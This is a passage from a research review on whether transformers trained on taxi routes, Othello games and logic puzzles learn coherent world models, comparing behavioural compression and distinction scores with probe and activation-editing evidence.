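Distinction has a similar problem, because two intersections picked at random are usually far apart and differ in many ways, whereas a model is more likely to confuse states that allow nearly the same routes. On the street map, Vafa and colleagues also compute the true boundary using only continuations of up to five moves. They report similar results with longer ones, but they would need a longer search for a pair of states like the two large Connect-4 boards, which some continuations separate only after 30 moves.

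The choice of histories affects even the legal-move rate. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) took a model trained on Othello games that people played to win and tested it on histories of random legal moves. The model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves.

### Worlds that are not finite automata

Some simple languages have no finite automaton. Poremba and Bun's example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A reader has to remember how many a's there were, and that number has no limit, so no finite set of states is enough. Nested brackets have the same problem, but board games don't, because they have a finite number of positions, however large.

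The definition of distinguishable histories still makes sense in these languages. Vafa and colleagues expect the ideas of compression and distinction to apply there too, but leave this to future work. Balogh and Jelasity's test already works with any rules that determine which continuations are valid.

Testing is harder with ordinary text, which has no such list of rules. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose a similar two-sided standard for it. A model should give the same answers to prompts that mean the same thing and different answers to prompts that express different intentions. A person has to judge which prompts are equivalent, whereas the automaton determines equivalence for streets and board games.

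### Legal but bad moves

Suppose strong Othello players choose a certain legal but disastrous move once in a thousand games. A perfect predictor of their play would give the move a probability of 0.001. With ε set to 0.01, the test counts the move as ruled out, so the predictor fails to recover the rules of Othello, even if it represents the board perfectly and applies every rule correctly.

This also lowers the other scores. If a boundary continuation includes a bad move, the model gives that move almost no probability after either history, so the continuation doesn't separate the two states. Compression can suffer because histories contain information about the players. Karvonen's chess models encoded the players' skill, and a model that does this should give blunders more probability after a weak opening than after a strong one, even if both lead to the same board. A blunder might get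 a probability of 0.015 after the weak opening and 0.005 after the strong one. The test counts this difference as a failure to recognize the board, even though the model used the extra information correctly.

Taxi routes pose the same problem. If a model is trained only on shortest paths, its data contain no legal turns that lead away from the destination, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict one. Random games avoid the problem because every legal move is equally likely. With ten legal moves, the model should give each a probability of about 10%, far above the threshold.

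Examples of valid play can't fully show which moves are illegal, because a move that never appears may just be unpopular. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method is guaranteed to learn every regular language (every language that a finite automaton can describe) exactly from valid examples alone. Soundness is a more attainable goal than exact learning.

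Whether giving a legal move a low probability is an error about the world depends on what the model is for. Vafa and colleagues open with the idea of extracting a city's map from a model trained on directions. For that purpose, a street that the model never suggests is missing from the map, whatever the reason. But a low probability is weak evidence about what the network represents, because the network may encode the move as legal and still predict that nobody will play it. A high probability for an illegal move is much stronger evidence of an error, since skilled players don't make illegal moves. Compression and distinction scores combine these two kinds of mistake.

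Linguists face a similar problem with grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. No probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones well. Even after corrections for length and word frequency, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. When the researchers compared pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time.

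The gain is modest, but the method would suit board games, where an exact match is easier to arrange. A researcher could take one bad move and two positions that differ by a single disc, so that the move is legal in one and illegal in the other. Suppose a model trained on championship games gave the move a probability of 0.001 where it is legal and 0.00001 where it isn't. If the same pattern held across many such pairs, the model would be distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones, even though a threshold of 0.01 would count both as ruled out.

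## What happened when models with decodable positions were tested on routes, games and puzzles?

Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction scores to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, to Li and colleagues' two Othello models, and to chatbots solving small logic puzzles. The Manhattan models matter most here because a probe could decode the taxi's position from all of them.

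### Three sets of taxi routes

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Every street has one of eight compass directions, and a typical intersection has two legal ways out. The researchers used records of taxi rides from early 2014. The records include only the pickup and dropoff points, so they generated the routes themselves.

One training set contains the shortest path for each ride, 2.9 million routes in all. A second set, "noisy shortest paths", simulates traffic by adding random delays to the streets in 50 different patterns, which gives 31 million routes. The third set contains 91 million random walks that are not based on the rides. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes a preset number of random legal turns. In all three sets, a route is written as its origin, destination, list of turns and an end marker.

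The shortest-path model had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. Given origin-destination pairs that were not in their training data, all three produced a valid route at least 96% of the time. The shortest-path model produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
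|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn scores are rounded, and no model was perfect. The models look almost equally good on the two older measures. On the new measures, the random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly but passes only half of the compression tests, and the other two models do badly on all of them.

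Even a perfect planner of shortest paths would lose points on distinction, because it rules out legal but inefficient turns. Compression is a fairer test of the shortest-path model, because the best way to a destination is the same however the taxi reached its current intersection. On the noisy routes, though, the turns so far are evidence about which traffic pattern applies, so a perfect predictor could continue differently after two routes that reach the same intersection, even with the same destination.

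That explanation doesn't apply to random walks. Once the position, the destination and the number of turns so far are fixed, earlier turns don't help predict later ones, and the two histories in each test have the same number of turns. The score of 0.50 is therefore a real shortfall, though its size depends heavily on the probability threshold. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after the two histories, the random-walk model scored 100%, so its disagreements arise later in the continuations.

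### Drawing the map behind the routes

To show what these scores mean on the ground, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and processed them one at a time:

1. Begin with the real intersections in their real places and no streets.
2. Follow a route's directions from its origin. If the map already has a street with the right label leaving the current intersection, take it.
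3. If it doesn't, but Manhattan has such a street, add the real one.
4. If Manhattan has no such street, add a false one to an intersection within half a mile. Choose the endpoint from which the route can continue longest before it needs another false street.
5. Give up on the route if it needs a new street at an intersection that already has four leaving it, or if it ends anywhere but its destination.

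The procedure favours the model, since it adds a false street only when no real one fits. Even so, the map for the random-walk model was covered in false streets. Some had impossible orientations, such as a street labelled northwest that ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers over other streets. Allowing longer streets or more streets per intersection didn't remove the problem.

About 20% of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes were invalid, a much higher rate than in the earlier test because random pairs of intersections are unlike the pairs in its training data. The procedure failed on 1,987 routes, about 700 more than were invalid, so false streets must have taken up places that valid routes needed. A false street stays on the map however rarely the model's routes use it, so any model that makes mistakes will produce a messier map as the number of routes grows.

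Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. As a control, they took a set of valid routes and changed one randomly chosen street label in some of them, matching the proportion of the model's routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from this set was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map reconstructed from the model's routes. They concluded that the model's errors are not just occasional transcription errors made with a correct map.

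The control rules out transcription errors, but those are unusually easy for the procedure to repair. Suppose a true route goes north from one intersection to the next, and the control changes "north" to "east". If no street runs east from the first intersection, the procedure can add one that leads to the correct next intersection. Every later direction in the route still works, so the error adds only one short, mislabeled street.

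A navigator with a perfect map could still lose track of where the taxi is. Its later directions would then suit some other intersection, perhaps several blocks away, and the procedure may have to draw a long false street to get there. A fairer control would take a perfect map, occasionally shift the navigator's estimate of its position, and let it plan the rest of the route from there. Without that control, the drawn map doesn't show whether the error is in the model's map or in its estimate of its position. Beckmann and colleagues, who examined the random-walk model's activations, argue that the error is in the position estimate.

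### Detours

In the detour test, researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn, as it generated a route, with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. In the random version they picked the replacement at random, and in the adversarial version they used the legal turn that the model rated least likely. The test doesn't depend on drawing a map. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

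| Training routes | Detours | 0% of turns | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

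The drop to 0.69 is worse than it looks, because most of those routes had no detour. A shortest path in the data has about 38 turns on average, so the chance that a route contains at least one detour is roughly

1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32

The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points with random detours and 33 with adversarial ones. The shortest-path model therefore seems to have failed on nearly every route with at least one detour.

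The test gave each turn a 1% chance of a detour, which is why it affected so many routes. No streets were closed, but Quanta Magazine describes the test as blocking 1% of them, and in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa also describes closing 1% of streets and gives an accuracy of 67%. The random-walk model coped with detours at half of its turns, although the MIT article says that detours made all the navigation models fail.

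### What the training routes contribute

The random-walk model had more parameters and far more data than the shortest-path model, so comparing only those two can't show that the kind of route matters. But the noisy model was as large as the random-walk model and processed more text in training (five passes over 1.7 billion tokens, compared with one pass over 4.7 billion), and it still did as badly as the shortest-path model. The most likely explanation is that efficient routes never include a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without learning what to do after one.

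Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar difference inside small transformers trained on grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like representation of the grid. Models trained on efficient paths relied on the list of directions at every layer, and one of them kept using the directions even after further training on random walks.

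Changing the training method while still training on shortest paths has helped little so far. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* retrained the shortest-path model and got almost the same results, with 0.926 for the probe, 0.108 for compression and 0.692 for valid routes with 1% detours. Its new objectives, which also train the model to predict several turns ahead, raised compression to at most 0.143 and valid routes to 0.733.

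Models trained on random walks had more room for improvement. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained for six passes over the data because performance was still improving after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues had used. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours, so some of the original incoherence came from stopping training early. Their own method also trains the model to predict its next internal state from the current state and the next token. This raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%, and the false streets on the drawn map became sparse and mostly short-range.

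Teoh and colleagues' results also show that, among models trained on random walks, a low compression score doesn't reliably predict trouble with detours. Another method they tried, which predicts several future tokens jointly, scored only 0.32 on compression, half as much as ordinary training, but still produced valid routes 87% of the time with detours. This weakens Vafa and colleagues' evidence that the scores measure something useful, which was that the model with the best scores also handled detours best.

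### Othello

The two Othello models differ even more sharply than the Manhattan ones:

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% random detours | Valid games, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

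Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, changed the synthetic model's moves by editing the board represented inside it. For this model, the internal evidence therefore agrees with the behavioural evidence. Its result on the compression test also shows that ordinary next-token training can produce a model that passes almost every time.

The championship model's compression score of 0.00 doesn't mean it never recognizes a position, because legal moves that strong players avoid can also cause failures. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because a game becomes invalid only when the model picks an illegal move.

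Vafa and colleagues say that the older tests had shown the two models performing similarly. That isn't quite right, given the championship model's error rate of 5.17% in Li and colleagues' tests, against 0.01% for the synthetic model. If the championship model's errors fell independently over a game of 60 moves, the share of games without an illegal move would be

0.9483⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04

With 10% detours the model scored 0.05, which is roughly what its ordinary error rate on human games would predict. Without detours it scored 1.00, but that score may reflect a single game, because a model that always plays its top move from the opening position plays the same game every time.

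Training data may again explain the difference between the models, though less clearly than in Manhattan, because the synthetic games were both random and far more numerous.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. For example, "B is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" each put B in the middle and leave the same two arrangements, so a coherent solver should accept the same further statements after either.

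The researchers couldn't get token probabilities from all the models, so they let each one reason step by step and then asked it whether a further statement was possible. To test compression, they found two lists of statements that led to the same state and tried the same five further statements after each list. A model failed if its answer for any of the five differed between the lists. They also measured how often the models solved puzzles with only one possible arrangement.

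| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper's text says that no model scored above 40% on compression, but its own table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.

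GPT-4 solved every puzzle but failed about four in five compression tests, scoring 0.21. If its answers to the five statements were independent, that score would mean its answers matched about 73% of the time (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21), compared with 50% for random yes-or-no answers. This is a poor result for such a small puzzle, but it doesn't show what the model represented, because each answer came from a separate chain of reasoning, and a slip in any of them would look the same as a failure to recognize the state.

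All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun of the puzzles with models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores are not a guide to current systems. *Grid-Bench* (2026) suggests that models still have difficulty keeping track of a state over long histories. The model is given the starting state of a small artificial world and a list of events, and has to report the complete state at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right in 95% of cases after one event and in 13% after 64. But a model could score badly on accuracy and still be consistent, if it gave the same wrong answer after every history that leads to the same state.

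### The incoherence objection

These results support an objection to treating probes as evidence of a world model. If a model uses a map to choose its turns, its routes should fit some map, even an inaccurate one, and its mistakes should be consistent, such as always turning into the same nonexistent street. The shortest-path model usually finds the best route, but its behaviour doesn't seem to follow this pattern. It continues differently after histories that lead to the same intersection and destination, and one unexpected turn usually ruins the route. Yet a linear probe reads its current intersection in Manhattan correctly 91% of the time. A probe can therefore find the right state in a model whose behaviour fits no single map, so decoding a board or a city's latitude doesn't show that a model has a coherent world model either.

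*Agentic Large Language Models* still lists the Manhattan study as evidence against world models. Vafa put the point even more strongly in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), saying that the model gives one map of Manhattan after a right turn and "a completely different map" after a left, and that it has no real conception of the city.

For the models trained on efficient routes, the objection is a convincing argument against relying on probes alone. For the random-walk model, "completely different" goes too far. That model distinguishes nearly all pairs of states, predicts the same next turn for histories that lead to the same state, and reaches most destinations even when someone else chooses three-quarters of its turns. Strictly speaking, its routes fit no single map, but the same is true of any model that occasionally makes an illegal turn where it usually makes legal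 ones, so what matters is the source of its errors.

The probe results don't show why the model makes illegal turns. Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to the last layer, where a decodable position may come too late to affect the route. They also tested it on ordinary routes, but most failures occurred on routes with detours or between random pairs of intersections. The study doesn't report what the probe reads at the moment of an illegal turn. A correct reading would mean that the model encodes its position but fails to use it properly, while a wrong one would mean that it has lost track of its position, which can happen even with a perfect map.

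## Do the navigation failures come from a wrong map or from errors in tracking position?

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the model trained on random walks to test whether its illegal turns come from false streets in its map or from wrong estimates of the taxi's position. They conclude that the map is highly accurate but that the model sometimes tracks the taxi's position incorrectly. Their evidence for this model is strong, although giving the model the right position prevents only some of the failures. The conclusion doesn't extend to the models trained on efficient routes, which did worst in Vafa and colleagues' tests.

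### Intersections and streets

For each intersection v, the researchers averaged the activation vectors from many moments when a taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average:

u(v) = c(v) − c̄

The result is a direction in the residual stream that represents that intersection. The taxi's position can be read by finding the average c(v) closest to the current vector. At layer 18 of 48, this method gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe. For 99.6% of intersections, it was right at least 90% of the time.

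To test whether the model uses this position, they moved the taxi inside the model. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same goal but need different moves to reach it. When the taxi had driven to X, they edited the vector at layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

If the model uses the encoded position, its next move should be the one that leads from T to the goal. This happened in 93% of the 200 cases that the researchers used to set the strength of the edit. It never happened without an edit, and it happened in 8% of cases when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The researchers then tested 4,202 intersections, and for 94% of them the edit worked more than half the time.

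A map also needs the streets that connect intersections. The direction for an intersection contains its legal turns. When the researchers passed the average vector for each intersection through the model's output step, they recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. But a list of legal turns doesn't include where each one leads, so they ran two further tests.

In the first test, they inserted the direction for one intersection into a short prompt, replaced the rest of the prompt's activations with averages, and added a move. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

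In the other, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move in that direction would reach, using the activations during a ride. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves, compared with 0.03% with shuffled targets.

The probe result is weaker evidence that the model stores streets than the percentage suggests. The intersection directions also contain latitude and longitude, which a linear readout recovered with an R² of 0.988 (compared with about 0.5 for a network with random weights). A probe for "north" could therefore have learned to pick an intersection a short way to the north, which would often be right in a city laid out as a grid, and shuffling the targets doesn't rule this out.

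The insertion test avoids this problem because no probe learns the connections, but its results can conflict with the probe's. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training, its top-five score on the insertion test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% between steps 30,000 and 300,000, while the probe's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They treat success on the insertion test as sufficient but not necessary evidence of streets. In the large model, both tests support a mostly correct street network.

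### Keeping track and heading for the goal

The model tracks its position by updating a running estimate, not by recounting all its moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information from earlier steps cut the accuracy of the current reading from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the information about earlier moves left it at 99.0%. The model draws on several past estimates for each update. Keeping only the latest estimate gave an accuracy of 60.0%, and keeping the last six gave 91.7%.

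A position and a street network are enough for legal driving, but reaching a destination also requires information about the goal. The researchers found a plane in the activations, which they call a goal compass, where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its goal with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction for 12 moves, the taxi went that way, also with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed it, the success rate for rides to goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal.

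They also found a direction that controls how much the model wanders. The model learned from random walks, so its routes are long, averaging 3.72 times the shortest length in one test. Subtracting this direction cut the average to 1.26 times, though slightly fewer rides ended at the goal. The model had never trained on efficient routes, yet a single kind of edit let it produce nearly efficient ones, which would be hard to explain if its map of the city were incoherent.

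### Many intersections in a small space

This model's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other. The model has directions for more than 4,500 intersections, so some of them must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Ninety percent of the variation among the intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, and each direction is on average 48.1° from its nearest neighbour.

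Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection also raises the reading for others. Let s be the strength of the signal along the direction of the true intersection, A, and θ the angle between the directions for A and another intersection, B. The signal for A gives B a reading of s cos θ. B overtakes A if noise adds more than

s − s cos θ = s(1 − cos θ)

to B's reading. A typical signal at the start of the researchers' compression tests was about 430. At an angle of 48.1°, noise would have to add 143 for B to overtake A, and typical noise along an intersection's direction was about 51. If the signal falls to 171, which is the median in one group of failures, noise only has to add 57.

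The researchers confirmed this by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the model had the right position. The model then made illegal moves.

Crowding doesn't fully explain the errors. The smaller random-walk models pack their intersections at least as tightly as the large one does, but they lose track of position less often on difficult rides. The large model's reading was wrong at 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for a small model with ordinary training and 0.24% for a small model with an extra training objective. That last model had the tightest packing of the three, with an average angle of 42.2°. How reliably a model produces a strong signal seems to matter more than how far apart it spaces its intersections.

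### Mistakes that don't show

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal turns, and 91% of intersections were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, where an affordance is something a situation allows you to do.

If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next turn will still be legal. Many position errors are of this kind, and the model can then use its earlier position estimates to recover the correct position. A high rate of legal turns can therefore hide these errors.

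The grouping appears early in training. By step 3,000 of 300,000, the small model's intersection directions gave the exact set of legal turns for 98.0% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably read only 21.8% of intersections from its activations. By step 30,000, the readable share had risen to 95.1%. The model seems to learn what kind of intersection it is at before it learns which one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports a similar grouping of Othello boards and is more critical of it.

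### What happens at an illegal turn

Vafa and colleagues drew their map from routes between random pairs of intersections. These pairs are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 such rides. The model reached the goal in 81% of them and made an illegal turn in 8.5%, so more than half of the failed rides had no illegal turn.

The illegal turns are concentrated in long rides that are still far from their goal. States at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. In this region, the position signal becomes much weaker. The researchers sorted the illegal turns by what the activations showed just before them:

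| State of the activations | Share of illegal turns (%) | Illegal probability removed by clearing the noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong intersection with a direction similar to the true one is strongest | 24.7 | 80 |
| the true intersection is strongest, but others interfere | 23.9 | 90 |
| an unrelated intersection is strongest | 28.7 | 63 |
| a signal to stop the ride is active, and noise is high | 16.2 | 74 |
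| illegal turns had almost no probability, but the model drew one by chance | 6.0 | – |
| unclassified | 0.5 | – |

The researchers cleared the noise by removing everything except the true intersection's signal from the part of the activations that holds the position. Strengthening the true signal instead also helped, removing 56% of the probability on illegal turns in the first group and 75% in the third. Both repairs use the researchers' knowledge of the taxi's true position, so the model couldn't make them itself. But they show that the later layers mostly produce legal turns when they receive a clean position. If the model's map had false streets at these intersections, a clean position wouldn't help.

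The researchers also caused errors deliberately by taking 400 states with the right position and pushing them towards a wrong intersection that was already partly active. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for pushes in random directions. All of those illegal moves were legal at the intersection the researchers had pushed towards. Errors like these can put a false street on a map drawn from a model's routes even if the model's own map doesn't contain it.

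When the model makes an illegal turn, a probe reads the wrong intersection in at least 53% of cases and the right one in at least 24%. "Losing its place" describes the first group well. In the second, the position is right but too noisy for the later layers to use properly, and a probe that reports only the strongest intersection would not reveal the problem.

If position errors caused all the failures, continually correcting the position should prevent nearly all of them. The researchers tried this by adding the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move:

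| Test | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| rides between random pairs without an illegal turn (%) | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| rides with frequent detours that reach the goal (%) | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The correction prevents about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only about a quarter of the detour failures. A better correction might prevent more, since a fixed adjustment at one layer doesn't remove the noise. Some detour failures have little to do with streets. In a separate run, the model ended 10.7% of rides by stopping in the wrong place. Even so, position errors explain the illegal turns better than they explain the other failures.

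### What the compression score measures

A model may get a low compression score even if it recognizes that two routes have led to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They argue that the errors arise afterwards, because the test samples long continuations, and a long continuation after a long route puts the model in the same unusual conditions that produce illegal turns.

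The full results of their experiment with different destinations, which used the same 60 pairs of routes throughout, support this.

| Moves to the goal | Median continuation (moves) | Illegal moves per thousand | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
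| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The model had the right intersection after both routes in 99.8% of these cases, so errors about the starting point can't explain the score's drop from 0.983 to 0.167. The score measures how consistently the model navigates the rest of the ride.

The link to illegal moves is less certain. Across the seven rows, the score and the rate of illegal moves have a correlation of −0.957, but both get worse as the goal gets farther away, which alone would produce a strong correlation. A pair of routes can also fail because, after one of them, the model gives a legal turn a probability just below the threshold. Sorting the disagreements into legal and illegal moves would show how much of the low score comes from position errors.

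A model can also score high on compression because it has hardly learned to distinguish anything and so treats different routes alike. This happened with the small model at step 200 of training, when it scored 0.404 although only 1.8% of its rides avoided an illegal turn.

### The models trained on efficient routes

The researchers applied the same tests to the models trained on shortest paths and to two smaller random-walk models. Teoh and colleagues had trained both smaller models, one of them with their own method, next-latent prediction.

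| Training | Intersections read reliably (%) | Intersections where moving the taxi works (%) | Next intersection, probe (%) | Rides without an illegal turn (%) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 12.7 | 14.9 | 23.5 | 71.7 | 0.101 |
| noisy shortest paths | 17.1 | 16.9 | 12.2 | 74.7 | 0.054 |
| random walks, large | 99.6 | 94.0 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 0.524 |
| random walks, small | 99.7 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 96.7 | 0.523 |
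| random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9 | 87.1 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 0.556 |

Both models trained on efficient routes have a working goal compass, but neither shows much sign of a usable street map. For these two models, the internal evidence agrees with the behaviour, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict of incoherence stands.

The shortest-path model also shows how a high probe score can mislead. A linear probe read the model's position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to change the taxi's position inside the model, the model made the right move for the new position in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% using the averages and 2.5% with no edit. The probe was much better at reading the position but worse at finding something that the model uses to choose its turns. Vafa and colleagues' table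 has an almost identical score to the probe's 92.3%, which would look excellent without the results of these edits.

### Can a map be coherent if the model often can't use it?

The random-walk model fails Vafa and colleagues' definition, which covers every possible history, however unusual, and nothing inside the model can change that. Beckmann and colleagues reproduce the low compression score. They dispute only that incoherent routes imply an incoherent map.

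The model represents each intersection with a single direction in its activations, which is active whichever way the taxi came. These directions give nearly the same legal turns as the real street network. The model seems to have one fairly accurate map but to track the taxi's position unreliably.

A ride across 32 intersections is unusual for this model only because its training rides were mostly between nearby points. Taxi rides of that length are ordinary, so a driver who gets lost on them is no more useful to a passenger than one with a bad map.

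The distinction matters more for fixing the model, since it suggests adding long, distant rides to the training data. It helps less with Vafa and colleagues' goal of extracting the map of a city that nobody has mapped. To find the direction for each intersection, the researchers had to know where the taxi was at every step, so they needed the true map to find the model's copy of it.

### Correspondence and use

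Beckmann and colleagues also claim that the model meets two philosophical conditions for representing a world: its internal structure matches the structure of the streets, and the model uses that match. The second condition is needed because structural matches are easy to find. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a structural match can help determine what something represents only if the system uses the match.

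*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. This match doesn't explain how the frog catches flies. The paper gives two requirements for a system to exploit a match. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between internal states, not just to individual states, and the system's success must depend on how closely those relations match the ones in the world.

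The edit that moves the taxi, which is the evidence Beckmann and colleagues cite for exploitation, doesn't establish the first requirement. The experiment replaces one intersection with another and checks a single move. A model that had memorized the right final move for each pair of intersection and goal would pass, even if it had no information about how the other streets connect.

The insertion test comes closer. The relevant relation there is that a certain move changes the direction representing one intersection into the direction representing the next, just as a street leads from one to the other. Since the model updates its position from earlier estimates, it probably relies on these links throughout a ride. A test over several moves is still missing. The researchers could move the taxi to T, let the model continue the ride, and check whether its turns follow the streets around T.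 Shih and colleagues used this kind of test when they checked whether a language model applied the next move to an edited state.

It is less clear whether a closer match leads to more success. When models trained on different kinds of data are compared, those with better street maps drive better. But among the random-walk models, the small one with ordinary training scores lower than the large one on both street tests, yet makes fewer illegal turns. A direct test would be to damage individual links inside the model and check whether routes fail at those streets. The evidence therefore supports a match and the use of single positions, but only partly supports the use of the street network as a whole. As for the layout of the city, Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses the coordinates in its intersection directions.

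### Training for coherence

An ordinary transformer has little reason to summarize a route in one place, because attention lets it look back at any earlier token. Next-latent prediction is meant to supply one. During training, a small extra network f receives the model's final-layer vector h(t) and the next token, and has to predict the next vector:

h(t + 1) ≈ f(h(t), next token)

Teoh and colleagues prove that if this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, h(t) contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. This is because h(t) gives the probabilities for the next token, f then gives the next vector, that vector gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence.

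The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same intersection get the same vector, since a vector that recorded the entire route would also satisfy it. But the trained model's vectors did become more compact, using about 53 dimensions by a standard measure, compared with 160 after ordinary training. Beckmann and colleagues measured a smaller gain in compression on these models (from 0.523 to 0.556) than Teoh and colleagues had (from 0.65 to 0.71).

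Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. On the same data, it made the vectors almost as compact as next-latent prediction did and helped as much with detours, but its compression score of 0.64 was no better than ordinary training's.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* explains how predicting further ahead can both help and hurt. Suppose one training route goes from A to C to E and another from B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a model to predict E two steps ahead makes C and D look interchangeable. The model then represents histories with the same future more similarly, but it also becomes more likely to step from A to D, which no training route does. In a small street network, predicting four tokens ahead raised the probability of such illegal shortcuts from 0.000022 to 0.000133.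 The paper's remedy, which ties each prediction to the model's actual later state, reduced it to 0.000082.

On the shortest-path routes through Manhattan, the remedy made the model's internal vectors for two routes to the same state more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.693 to 0.851. But the compression score barely rose, so similar internal states are not enough for coherent behaviour.

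### Wrong answers when the right fact is decodable

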